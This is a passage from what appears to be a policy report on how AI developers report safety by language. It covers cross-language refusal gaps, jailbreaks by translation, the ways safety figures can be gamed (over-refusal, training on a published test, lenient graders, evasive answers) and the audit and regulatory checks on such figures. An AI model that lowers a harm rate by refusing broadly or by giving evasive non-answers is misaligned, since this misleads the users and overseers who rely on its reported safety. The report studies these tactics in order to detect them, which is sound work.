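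This differs from the finding in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that models often fail to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones outside English. The disagreement affects how to improve refusals. If a model recognises harm in Hausa but doesn't refuse, training it on a modest number of Hausa refusals might be enough. If it doesn't recognise the harm, it needs to learn more Hausa first.

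### Where the gap has narrowed

The first well-known tests found a large gap between English and low-resource languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach, who got past a widely used model's safeguards less than 1 percent of the time with requests in English, but 79 percent of the time when they translated the requests into low-resource languages. Leading models now handle plain harmful requests much better. In Zhang and colleagues' test of ten languages, including Swahili, Javanese and Bengali, overall failure rates were 4.2 to 6.6 percent for GPT configurations and 2.3 to 4.4 percent for Claude. GPT models often still did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but translation alone no longer gets past their safeguards in most cases.

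Refusals of ordinary medical questions have almost disappeared. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 such questions to four models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 1.5 percent in Swahili and 2 percent in Zulu, which account for nearly all its refusals. GPT-5.4 refused about two of the 3,600 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These were exam-style questions that weren't chosen to sound dangerous, so over-refusal could still be common for requests that do.

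The gap remains wide for small open models, with a 43.9 percent refusal rate in low-resource languages. Anyone can download these models and build them into a product. The gap can also reappear in large commercial models under deliberate attack. Under one attack in Ma and colleagues' tests, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe answers 97 percent of the time in English but 3 percent of the time in Chinese, which has more than a billion speakers and abundant online text.

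## How the figures can be gamed and how to catch it

The fictional developer's worst result is 18 percent harmful compliance in Hausa. Once the developer publishes that figure, customers and journalists will compare it with other developers' figures, and the staff responsible will want to lower it. They could make the chatbot safer in Hausa or change how they count harmful compliance, which is usually easier.

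### Why a published measure invites gaming

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in the economy tend to break down when governments use them for control. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives a classroom example. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, so she announces that the number of questions will count toward the grade. Students then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning, and the number no longer shows who is learning.

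Red-teaming hours could also become misleading. Today, a developer that spends many hours on Hausa probably takes Hausa speakers seriously in other ways too. If customers start choosing chatbots by their Hausa red-teaming hours, a developer can pay for those hours without doing anything else for Hausa speakers.

The figures can mislead even when nobody is cheating. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the ways a measure can fail to represent a goal. The measure may track the goal only loosely, or only at ordinary values. Raising the measure may not advance the goal, because one doesn't cause the other. Someone may also manipulate the measure, which is the only case that requires bad intent.

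*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that harm is more likely when the gap between measure and goal is occasionally enormous. Safety reporting could produce both forms. Thousands of reworded copies of the same Hausa examples would be mostly useless, while a chatbot that refused nearly everything in Hausa would leave its users worse off.

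### What happened in the EU's moderation database

Platforms' moderation records show how unreliable self-reported data can be even when nobody intends to deceive. Since September 2023, large platforms have had to send the European Commission a record of each decision to remove or restrict content, with the reason, the date and whether software made the decision. The Commission publishes these records in a database. Platforms may leave the field for the content's language blank.

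Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million records that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. None of the eight had filled in the language field. Most of them probably knew the language, since they need it to moderate posts and sell targeted advertising, and the researchers presume that they skipped the field because it was optional. *Trading nuance for scale* found the same omission in 439 million records. The European Commission revised the database in July 2025, but the language field is still optional, according to *API and Schema*, the Commission's filing guide for platforms.

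Making a field compulsory helps, but platforms can still fill it with vague or impossible entries. In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) studied 1.58 billion records from 2024. Platforms always gave the required reason for a decision, but on average they chose one vague catch-all category 41 percent of the time, barely down from 43 percent in the database's first months. TikTok also filed about 12,000 records dated as if it had acted on content before anyone posted it. The Commission's system rejects records that lack a required field, but its instructions list no rule against impossible dates.

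Platforms also publish totals in their half-yearly reports, so outsiders can compare the two sources. Trujillo and colleagues did this for the first harmonised reports, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its own rules.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
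| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Some mismatches between the platforms' reports and the database have innocent explanations. In 2023, Snapchat recorded hundreds of notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that EU countries appoint to report illegal content, before any country had appointed one. Snapchat already ran its own programme with that name. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automatic removal in their reports but marked no decision in the database as fully automated, perhaps because staff check the software's accuracy afterwards. X had the worst database records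 of the eight platforms but some of the best reports, which suggests that separate teams prepare them.

Platforms may also be opaque on purpose, as Shahi and colleagues acknowledge. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that self-reporting lets platforms choose what to disclose, and that the forms let them comply with minimal detail. *Trading nuance for scale* cites a warning in *Automated Transparency* (2024) that platforms may use the database strategically to show that they comply. A reader usually can't tell these causes apart and often doesn't need to, because the figures are wrong either way and the same checks would catch them.

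An AI developer that reports by language should therefore make language a required field in its own logs and have software reject impossible entries. Trujillo and colleagues recommend automatic checks of this kind before platforms publish. These would have caught TikTok's use of country codes for seven of the 24 languages, such as Ireland's code for Irish. But software can't check whether a valid entry is true. The mismatches in the table were found only because platforms report the same work twice. AI developers usually report theirs once, so there is usually no second report to compare.

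### Inflating the effort

Some of the moves open to a developer have already distorted published data somewhere, whether or not anyone intended it. Others are only possible.

Double counting is documented, at least for moderators, who may appear under every language they know. Suppose bilingual testers worked 900 of the fictional developer's 8,000 English hours, and the developer also counts those hours under Hindi because the testers speak it. Hindi's recorded hours double to 1,800, its share rises from 9 to 16.5 percent, and its allocation ratio rises from 0.28 to 0.56, even though nobody has done any more testing in Hindi.

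The rows now add up to 10,900 hours, although the developer paid for only 10,000. A reader would miss this discrepancy if the developer published only percentages, because those still add up to 100. The developer should publish the hours, assign each hour to one language or to a "mixed" row, and state a total that matches its payroll and contractors' invoices.

Padding is also documented, since Onuoha and colleagues found the same Swahili tweets in several public datasets. The fictional developer's 12,000 Hausa safety examples come from 1,400 distinct source prompts. If software makes ten reworded copies of each of the 3,000 machine-translated examples, the total rises to 42,000 but the number of source prompts stays at 1,400, so the average prompt accounts for 30 examples instead of about nine. Publishing the number of source prompts beside the total is enough to expose this.

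A developer could also machine-translate thousands of English prompts that it had never used in Hausa, which would raise the number of source prompts too. Counts by origin would show that all the added prompts were machine-translated. This is padding only if the developer presents them as something better than machine translations.

A minimum requirement gives developers a different reason to inflate their figures. If a regulator required 500 hours of red-teaming in every supported language, a developer with 470 might round up, or count a few afternoons when little testing was done. *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service* (Quinn, Bird and Lilford, 2024) describes a way to look for this. When hospitals set priorities by a target instead of by clinical need, an unusual number of them will only just meet it. A regulator could likewise check whether many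 languages have between 500 and 520 hours and hardly any have between 480 and 500. A spike wouldn't prove cheating, since a developer that planned for 500 hours would end up there honestly, but it would show the regulator where to ask for the logs.

### Flattering the results

The easiest way to reduce harmful compliance in Hausa is to refuse most requests. The developer could set its filter to block most Hausa messages that mention money, medicine or violence. Harmful compliance would fall from 18 to 2 percent, as low as in English, but over-refusal would rise from 15 to 60 percent. Of the 1,000 test requests in Hausa, the chatbot would handle 310 wrongly, up from 165.

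Olmo showed this pattern after training on MSafeTemp, though nobody was trying to flatter the results. Publishing both rates for each language exposes it. Pooled rates wouldn't be enough. Because Hausa accounts for only 5 percent of conversations, the developer's average over-refusal rate would rise from 4.65 to 6.9 percent, which would look like a modest decline in quality across all languages rather than a collapse in one.

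The developer could also remove Hausa from its list of supported languages. Its average harmful compliance would fall from 3.85 to 3.1 percent, although the model hadn't changed and people could go on using it in Hausa. A list that gets shorter while the average improves is a sign of this, but gaming is hard to prove because a company may have good reasons to stop supporting a language. The report, like the minimum of safety work, should therefore cover every language in regular use, supported or not. It should also state what share of all conversations the tested languages make up, which would fall from 100 to 95 percent if Hausa were dropped.

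An average can also improve without any change to the list. Suppose that next year English has 60 percent of conversations, Spanish 25, Hindi 13 and Hausa 2, and that harmful compliance rises slightly in all four, to 2.2, 3.2, 6.5 and 20 percent. The average still falls, from 3.85 to about 3.4 percent, because English, the safest language, has a larger share of conversations. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. Manheim describes a case from education, in which diverse areas ranked worse overall but served every group of students better, and recommends comparing the groups directly. A developer following this advice would give each language its own row and use last year's shares for both years when showing a trend in the average.

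A developer that reports a plain average across languages can improve that average by adding easy languages. The fictional developer's plain average is 7.25 percent. If it adds Portuguese, Italian, Catalan and Galician, and the chatbot does as well in each as in Spanish, the average drops to about 5.1 percent and the developer can advertise tests in eight languages. Readers can spot this when the new languages all resemble ones the developer already served well.

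The countermeasure is to choose the languages by a rule written before anyone sees the results. The developer might test every language that accounts for at least 1 percent of conversations, plus three chosen at random from the rest. Randomisation makes gaming less rewarding, according to Manheim, though people may find it unfair. A developer might object if its results were worse one year because Amharic was chosen, but it could also publish the results from earlier draws.

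Training on the published test is harder to see. If the developer releases its 500 harmful Hausa requests so that others can repeat the test, it can also teach the chatbot to refuse those 500. The chatbot might then comply with only 4 percent of them but still comply with 17 percent of 500 new requests from the same writers. With samples of that size, chance would almost never produce such a gap. But the developer can train on the test by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where published tests end up.

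Test writers can keep part of the test secret, and Manheim notes that secrecy works best when they use a test once and then replace it. Adding tests in more languages wouldn't help if the developer had trained on all the tests. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where examining students in more subjects doesn't stop cheating.

The developer might also pick a lenient grader. Even graders chosen in good faith miss some harmful answers, and they miss more in some languages than others. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers in Hausa is 18 percent and two automated graders each wrongly flag 2 percent of the safe answers. A grader that catches 90 percent of the harmful answers will report a rate of 17.8 percent, and one that catches half will report 10.6 percent. A developer could try both and publish the lower figure without falsifying any answers. This is only a possibility, but a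 change of grader just before a large improvement would be a reason to suspect it. The defence is to publish how often the grader agrees with native speakers in each language, separately for harmful and harmless answers.

### Changing definitions between reports

Changes to definitions can mislead readers even when they are made for good reasons. When the European Commission revised its database of content moderation decisions in July 2025, it renamed some categories and dropped others. The category for pornography or sexualised content, which had been the most common reason for decisions on Pinterest and X in the first 100 days, has no direct successor. Someone who counted records by category could wrongly conclude that platforms had stopped removing pornography overnight. To prevent such mistakes, the Commission published a table that matches old labels with new ones, and kept the older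 records under the old labels.

A developer has many ways to improve the figures in a safety report by changing how it counts. If a third of the chatbot's 90 harmful Hausa answers began with a warning, classifying those answers as acceptable would lower the harmful compliance rate from 18 to 12 percent. Counting Hinglish conversations as English would improve Hindi's allocation ratio. Both changes are defensible enough that a company might adopt them sincerely, especially if they improved its figures.

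The usual sign is a jump in many languages at once, or in exactly the languages that the change affects. The developer should grade the same answers under both definitions for one reporting period and publish both results, so readers can see that six points of the improvement came from the new rule. A table of old and new labels isn't enough, because readers can't recalculate a rate without the answers. A bare warning that results aren't comparable, like Google DeepMind's, is honest but leaves readers with no trend.

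### Whether gameable figures are worse than none

In 2009, New Zealand set a target for 95 percent of emergency patients to be admitted, discharged or transferred within six hours. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) studied how and why gaming of the target varied across four organisations. Hamblin and Shuker (2020) respond in *Beyond Targets* that tight targets reflect a lack of trust in professionals and may have worsened that lack of trust. They would rather have patients, local providers and central agencies agree on local measures that serve broad national goals. An AI developer could similarly agree with Hausa-speaking health workers and teachers on what to test, instead of aiming for a number that makes sense in California.

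Bad figures can also do direct harm. A clinic that sees a harmful compliance rate of 2 percent in Hausa may recommend a chatbot that refuses to answer most of its patients' questions. A developer may move money from work that is left out of the table to work that appears in it. Manheim accepts that organisations should abandon a measure when its perverse effects outweigh the benefit of better incentives.

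But gaming isn't the only response to targets. *Improving access to services for psychotic patients*, a study of a waiting-time target in mental health care, cites earlier evidence that health providers respond to such targets as intended. A published figure with no reward attached should create less pressure than a target with a penalty, although journalists will probably turn any set of figures into a ranking.

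Some defences make the figures hard to game. Suppose Hindi testers cost $40 an hour. The 900 extra hours that the developer falsely claimed would have cost $36,000. Doing that testing would still be simpler than faking it in a log that must reconcile with other records, because the developer would need Hindi prompts, the chatbot's answers to them, matching invoices, a believable number of faults and several people willing to keep quiet.

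This argument is weaker for results. Making a chatbot safer in Hausa may take months and might not work, while training it on a published test takes much less effort. Paired measures reveal when a developer has lowered one error rate simply by letting the other rise, and fixed definitions prevent it from choosing the most flattering rule after seeing the answers.

How much a company can game its figures therefore depends on which ones it publishes. A single headline figure, such as an average across languages or one allocation ratio, may well be worse than no figure, because nearly every move described above can make it look better. A table with both error rates for each language, hours that add up correctly and a fixed list of languages is hard enough to game that it will usually give readers some accurate information.

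### Moves that survive these defences

The developer could move the 900 bilingual hours from English to Hindi instead of counting them twice. English would have 7,100 hours, Hindi 1,800, and the total would still be 10,000. Hindi's allocation ratio would rise to 0.63, even higher than with double counting. A reader might detect this from the number of prompts in the log. If testers normally write ten prompts an hour, 900 real hours of Hindi testing would produce about 9,000 prompts, or only five for each of the 1,800 hours claimed. But few readers would know to ask for the number of prompts.

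A developer can also mislabel people and text, such as by describing a tester with two years of evening classes as a native speaker, or synthetic examples as native-authored. Comparing the number of examples with the hours spent writing them sometimes reveals an exaggeration. If the developer claimed 5,000 native-authored Hausa examples from 180 hours of writing, its writers would have had to finish one about every two minutes. A claim of 600 examples from the same hours would pass this check, even if software had written 400 of them.

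Easy test requests are even harder to detect from a report. A developer can write harmful requests so blatant that any model would refuse them, and harmless ones so bland that no model would. Both error rates would then look excellent in every language, year after year. Keeping the definitions fixed wouldn't help, because the test would stay just as easy. Fixed definitions also preserve gaps in the test. If it has never included long conversations, the figures give a developer no reason to make them safer in Hausa.

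A developer can game even paired measures with evasive answers. The mother who asks in Bengali how to kill lice might get a paragraph about the importance of hygiene. The chatbot hasn't refused, so a grader who looks only for refusals would record a success. If the chatbot answered thousands of sensitive questions this way, the developer could report low rates of both harmful compliance and over-refusal. To catch this, native speakers would have to judge whether the answers to harmless requests were useful, which takes longer than checking for a refusal.

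Keeping a test secret protects against training on it, but a company that writes its own test can't easily hide it from the people who train the model. In *Games People Play*, Lines (2020) asks whether anyone can trust the New Zealand hospitals' performance figures without independent verification. A developer's own test results probably can't be trusted without such verification whenever the staff who need a good score can also see the questions.

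## Having outsiders check the figures

An outsider who wants to verify the fictional developer's report has to use several sources, because each covers only part of it. These include payroll records, to check who wrote the chatbot's training examples, and tests of the chatbot, to check how it answers in Hausa.

| Figure | Check | Access needed | What the check can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming hours | Compare the log with payroll and invoices, then read the prompts from a sample of hours | Payroll, invoices, the log and the prompts | Whether the testers tried hard |
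| Safety training data | Trace a random sample of examples to their authors | The data, drafts and payment records | Whether the examples changed the model |
| Refusal quality | Run a secret test written by native speakers | The finished product, and the model without filters | How much work the developer did |
| Share of conversations | Repeat the language count on a random sample | Conversations, read inside the developer's systems | How many people avoid the language because the answers are poor |

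### Records and secret tests

An auditor can quickly confirm the total number of hours from payroll and invoices. These records are less useful for checking the split between languages, because a contractor may bill for a whole project, so the developer should require contractors to list hours by language. Even then, a developer could move 900 bilingual hours from English to Hindi without changing the total. To check for this, an auditor could pick 20 of the 1,800 claimed Hindi hours at random and ask for the prompts testers sent during those hours. If half the claimed hours contained no Hindi, the chance of all 20 containing some would be about one in a million. Anyone who can recognise Hindi can do this check, but only an experienced Hindi-speaking tester can judge whether the prompts were good.

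Sampling also works for training data. If the developer claims 600 native-authored Hausa examples and 5 percent are falsely labeled, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false label. The auditor has to see who wrote each sampled example, when, and for what pay, and should phone a few of the writers, because a reader may not be able to tell a language model's Hausa from a person's.

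The developer must also show that this was the data it trained on. At the time of training, it can record a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file is the original, but doesn't rule out that the developer also used other files.

To check refusal quality, outsiders need their own requests, which are hard to keep secret because the developer receives each one sent to the chatbot. The developer would have to agree not to train on the requests, and the outsiders should still replace them after each round. They also need the developer's permission, since hundreds of harmful requests look like abuse and could get their accounts suspended. They should send some requests from ordinary accounts, in case the developer gives known testers a more cautious version of the chatbot.

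Suppose the outsiders find that a model complies with 26 percent of harmful requests in Hausa, while the developer reported 18 percent. With 500 requests in each test, chance would rarely produce such a gap. The developer may have trained on its own test or used a lenient grader, or the outsiders may have written harder requests. Regrading the developer's answers would test whether the grader was lenient. To test whether their requests were harder, the outsiders could give both sets to a model whose developer had seen neither. If that model also did about eight points worse on the new set, the requests were probably harder.

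Government institutes jointly tested two open models in ten languages, which shows that outsiders can organise tests on this scale. But the institutes chose models that anyone can download, so they didn't need a developer's cooperation.

### What auditors found at the platforms

Outside auditors have already done two rounds of checks on social media companies' figures by language. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires each very large platform or search engine to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company met its duties under the Act, including the duty to report its number of moderators and the accuracy of its moderation for each language.

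Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the first audits, which covered 19 platforms and search engines. Almost half of the platforms didn't fully meet the article on moderators and languages. X's auditor wrote that the company "declined to engage in a live discussion on qualifications and linguistic expertise". Booking.com left out accuracy rates for five official languages, and its auditors considered the gaps serious enough to stop testing. Amazon sorted its figures by store instead of by language. Meta admitted miscalculating its moderator figures in two successive reports. LinkedIn's auditors couldn't reach a conclusion because the company had no documented list of the steps that produced its figures.

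The second round went better, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The table shows the auditors' opinions on individual duties.

| | First audits | Second audits |
|---|---|---|
| All duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| All duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| All duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Moderators and accuracy by language: negative | 31% | 14% |

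The 14 percent is three platforms out of 21. Another seven received comments on the language article, and nine, fewer than half, received a clean opinion. Auditors again found that some platforms hadn't published accuracy by language.

Some of the overall improvement may not be real. Four platforms were new to the second round, so the two columns don't cover the same companies. KPMG is also one of the firms that carry out these audits, so it has some interest in showing that they work.

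The standards were loose too. Zornetta found that auditors judged platforms against compliance benchmarks that the platforms could define themselves. YouTube, for example, gave itself four days to send its moderation decisions to the EU's database and missed that deadline for 14 percent of them. A company that gave itself two weeks could have passed.

X replaced its auditor after a critical first report, while the other companies kept theirs, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). In the second round, X's new auditor gave no negative opinion on any single duty, though its overall opinion was negative because of European Commission investigations. X may have improved, but changing auditors after a bad report is also an obvious way to get a better report. An AI developer's auditor would be more credible if a regulator chose it and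 the developer only paid.

The auditors mostly don't seem to have tested the accuracy of the language figures. They checked whether the company had reported the figures and could explain them. In discussing this article, neither Zornetta nor KPMG mentions an auditor who tested moderators' Polish or regraded a sample of decisions in Polish. KPMG also found that many reports didn't consistently state how the auditors had tested each duty. A positive opinion on the language figures is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

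Auditors can do more, because they can check published figures against a company's internal data. Zalando's auditors applied the company's own methods to its moderation data and got different numbers from the ones it had published. But X's first auditor missed a discrepancy that researchers found by comparing two public sources. X had reported 19,828 automated actions against content, while the EU's database contained no record from X of an automated decision. The auditor still found X fully compliant with its duty to send records to the database.

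The audits may nevertheless have changed what some companies publish. Meta's auditors found no accuracy figures by language in its transparency reports. After that first round, Meta (2024) said it was working on the missing details, and by early 2026 Facebook and Instagram were reporting accuracy for 24 languages. Auditors had faulted YouTube and Snapchat for the same omission, but both were still reporting by country. All four platforms had the same new EU template by then, so neither the template nor an audit was enough to make every company comply.

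### What the law requires of AI developers

Neither the EU's rules on training data nor California's frontier AI law imposes a comparable duty on AI developers. Both mention languages, but a developer can comply without disclosing how it divided its safety work among languages.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary has to cover every stage of training, including alignment, when safety examples are added. One stated aim is to help businesses that build on a model judge the diversity of its data, so that they can respect "language and cultural diversity". But developers only have to give the amount of each type of data, such as text or images, as one of three very broad ranges, and they don't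 have to disclose the exact mix. They can describe the languages in a sentence, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

Compliance also started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries as of 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, so it can't fill the gap for every developer.

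California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new model. The report must list "the languages supported by the frontier model", according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). The fictional developer would comply by writing "English, Spanish, Hindi, Hausa", whether it had spent 100 hours testing Hausa or none. The law also forbids materially false statements, but only about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Falsely claiming 900 hours of hate speech testing in Hindi would probably not violate that ban, though it might break other laws.

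The list of languages is still useful because it puts the developer's claim of support on public record. A journalist or regulator can compare that claim with the safety results the developer publishes for each language.

### Regulators who can simply ask

A regulator with the power to demand answers can ask about languages even if no law mentions them. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can send a company questions that it must answer. The government's underlying safety standards, the Basic Online Safety Expectations, aren't enforceable, so a company may legally have no moderators who speak Vietnamese, though it would have to disclose that if eSafety asked.

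In March 2024 eSafety asked six companies how they dealt with terrorist and violent extremist material, including which languages they covered. The table gives the answers published in eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025). The five most common languages in Australian homes after English are Arabic, Cantonese, Mandarin, Vietnamese and Punjabi. The last column shows how many of these five the moderators covered.

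| Company | Languages of human moderators | Languages of automated text detection | Top five home languages covered by moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 109 | 101 | 5 |
| Google | 80 | 104 (YouTube) | 5 |
| Telegram | 47 | no list | 2 |
| Reddit | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| WhatsApp | 6 | 99 | 1 |

Comparing coverage with the languages people speak at home is more informative than counting the languages covered. Telegram covered 47 languages but missed three of the five that matter most in Australia. It also told eSafety that it kept no list of the languages in the training data for its detection tools, a fact that a voluntary report would probably have left out.

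A language can be counted as covered if it has just one moderator, as with Facebook's claim to cover 70 languages. A legal duty to answer also doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Meta gave eSafety response times for some private messages but warned that the data "cannot be verified or validated".

The sixth company, X, challenged its notice before a tribunal, so eSafety's report has no answers from it. Telegram replied five months late, and eSafety issued it a penalty notice for A$957,780 (eSafety, 2025).

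AI companies have received such notices too. In October 2025 eSafety questioned four companies that offer AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. It asked about safety staff, red-teaming and training data, according to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety and Chai had 6.5, while Nomi and Chub AI had nobody dedicated to it. The published list of topics doesn't mention languages, but eSafety could presumably ask about red-teaming hours in Vietnamese in its next notice.

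The three powers compare as follows.

| | Information about languages | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | A general description | The public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A list of supported languages | The public | $1 million per violation |
| eSafety notice | Whatever eSafety asks for | eSafety, which can publish a summary | A$825,000 a day for failing to comply |

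eSafety's power is the most flexible of the three, but its reach depends on what the regulator thinks to ask and has time to read. It had sent 27 one-off and eight periodic notices since early 2022, according to eSafety (2026). It also has little reason to ask about Hausa, which few Australians speak. Regulators in countries where many people speak Hausa would need a similar power, and enough influence over a foreign developer to use it. Chub AI responded to eSafety's questions by withdrawing from Australia, and a developer might give up a small market just as readily.

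The Australian Government's *Digital duty of care for Australia* (2026) proposes letting the communications minister, or eSafety at the minister's direction, make binding rules on how online services comply with a new duty of care. Such a rule could permanently require services to answer questions about languages that they are now asked only occasionally.

### Trade secrets

Companies can object that publishing figures by language would help competitors. A sudden rise in Indonesian red-teaming might reveal a planned launch in Indonesia, and a detailed training mix might show a rival what works. The objection is reasonable for the training mix. It is weaker for last year's hours, since social media platforms must already publish moderator counts. It is weakest for error rates, which a competitor can measure with an ordinary account.

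A developer could publish ranges instead of exact figures, but wide ranges would hide the differences readers want to know about. If the ranges were 100 to 999 and 1,000 to 9,999 hours of testing, Hausa (100 hours) would look the same as Hindi (900), and Spanish (1,000) the same as English (8,000). The developer could also raise Hausa testing to 900 hours, or cut English testing to 1,000, without changing its report.

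Ranges that double at each step would work better. Hausa would fall between 100 and 199 hours, Hindi and Spanish between 800 and 1,599, and English between 6,400 and 12,799. Readers would know that English got between 32 and 128 times as much testing as Hausa. They would still miss a rise from 100 to 190 hours, and they would need an auditor to check whether the rows add up to the total.

California's redaction rules offer another compromise. A developer may remove trade secrets from its published documents, but it must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. Readers then at least know that a figure exists, and an investigator can ask for it later.

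### Cost for small developers

Testing many languages could be expensive for a company with ten employees, though a large developer would hardly notice the expense. Suppose native speakers earn $40 an hour, and take six minutes to write each of 1,000 requests and three minutes to grade each answer. Each language would then take 150 hours and cost $6,000, so 40 languages would cost $240,000.

Both laws already require less of smaller companies. In the EU's training-data summary, small firms can list fewer of the websites they collected text from. California requires every frontier developer to list the languages its models support, but only large ones must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

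A full exemption for small companies would be a mistake, because they can still have vulnerable users. Nomi had seven employees and offered companions that some Australian children had used. Small companies also often build on open models, whose safeguards tend to be weakest in low-resource languages. It would make more sense to excuse them from detailed reports on hours and training data but still require them to report error rates for the languages they advertise.

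A public institute could reduce the cost further by writing one test per language for all companies to use. In the example, each company would then pay only for grading, about $2,000 per language. But the more companies use a test, the harder it is to keep secret, and anything its writers overlooked would go untested at every company.

### Directing attackers to the weakest language

If the fictional developer reports that its model complies with 18 percent of harmful requests in Hausa, people who want harmful help will know which language to try. But attackers can find such weaknesses without a report, as Haugen argued about Facebook. An attacker who sent twenty harmful requests in each of the four languages would on average get three or four harmful answers in Hausa and fewer than one in English, so the report would save them perhaps an hour.

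The objection is much stronger when failures are rare and the harm is severe. If a chatbot gave useful help with a biological weapon once in 1,000 requests in Hausa and once in 10,000 in English, an attacker would need thousands of attempts to discover the difference, and the developer would have a good chance of suspending the account first. Publishing the two rates would let the attacker learn the difference without making those attempts.

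One option is to delay publication until the developer has fixed the weakness. Security researchers often do this with software flaws, commonly giving the company 90 days to fix them. Without a deadline, though, a developer that never fixed its Hausa safeguards would never have to publish. The fictional developer had fixed only 10 of the 40 faults its testers found in Hausa, so readers could wait for years. Even during a 90-day delay, a clinic might recommend the chatbot to Hausa-speaking patients without knowing about the weakness. The developer could reduce this risk by warning immediately that its Hausa safeguards are weak, and publishing the rates and details later.

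Developers could also give the full figures only to regulators. California does something similar for risks from models that developers use internally. Developers send summaries of their assessments of these risks to a state office, which must keep them confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. This is probably the right choice for figures about biological weapons and serious cyberattacks.

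For ordinary harms, withholding the figures from the public would give up too much. Hausa speakers couldn't learn that the chatbot is less safe in their language, and business customers couldn't compare products. A regulator may also have no Hausa speakers on its staff and no political reason to care. Outsiders couldn't catch mistakes that officials and auditors overlook, whereas researchers caught such mistakes by comparing X's report with the EU's database.
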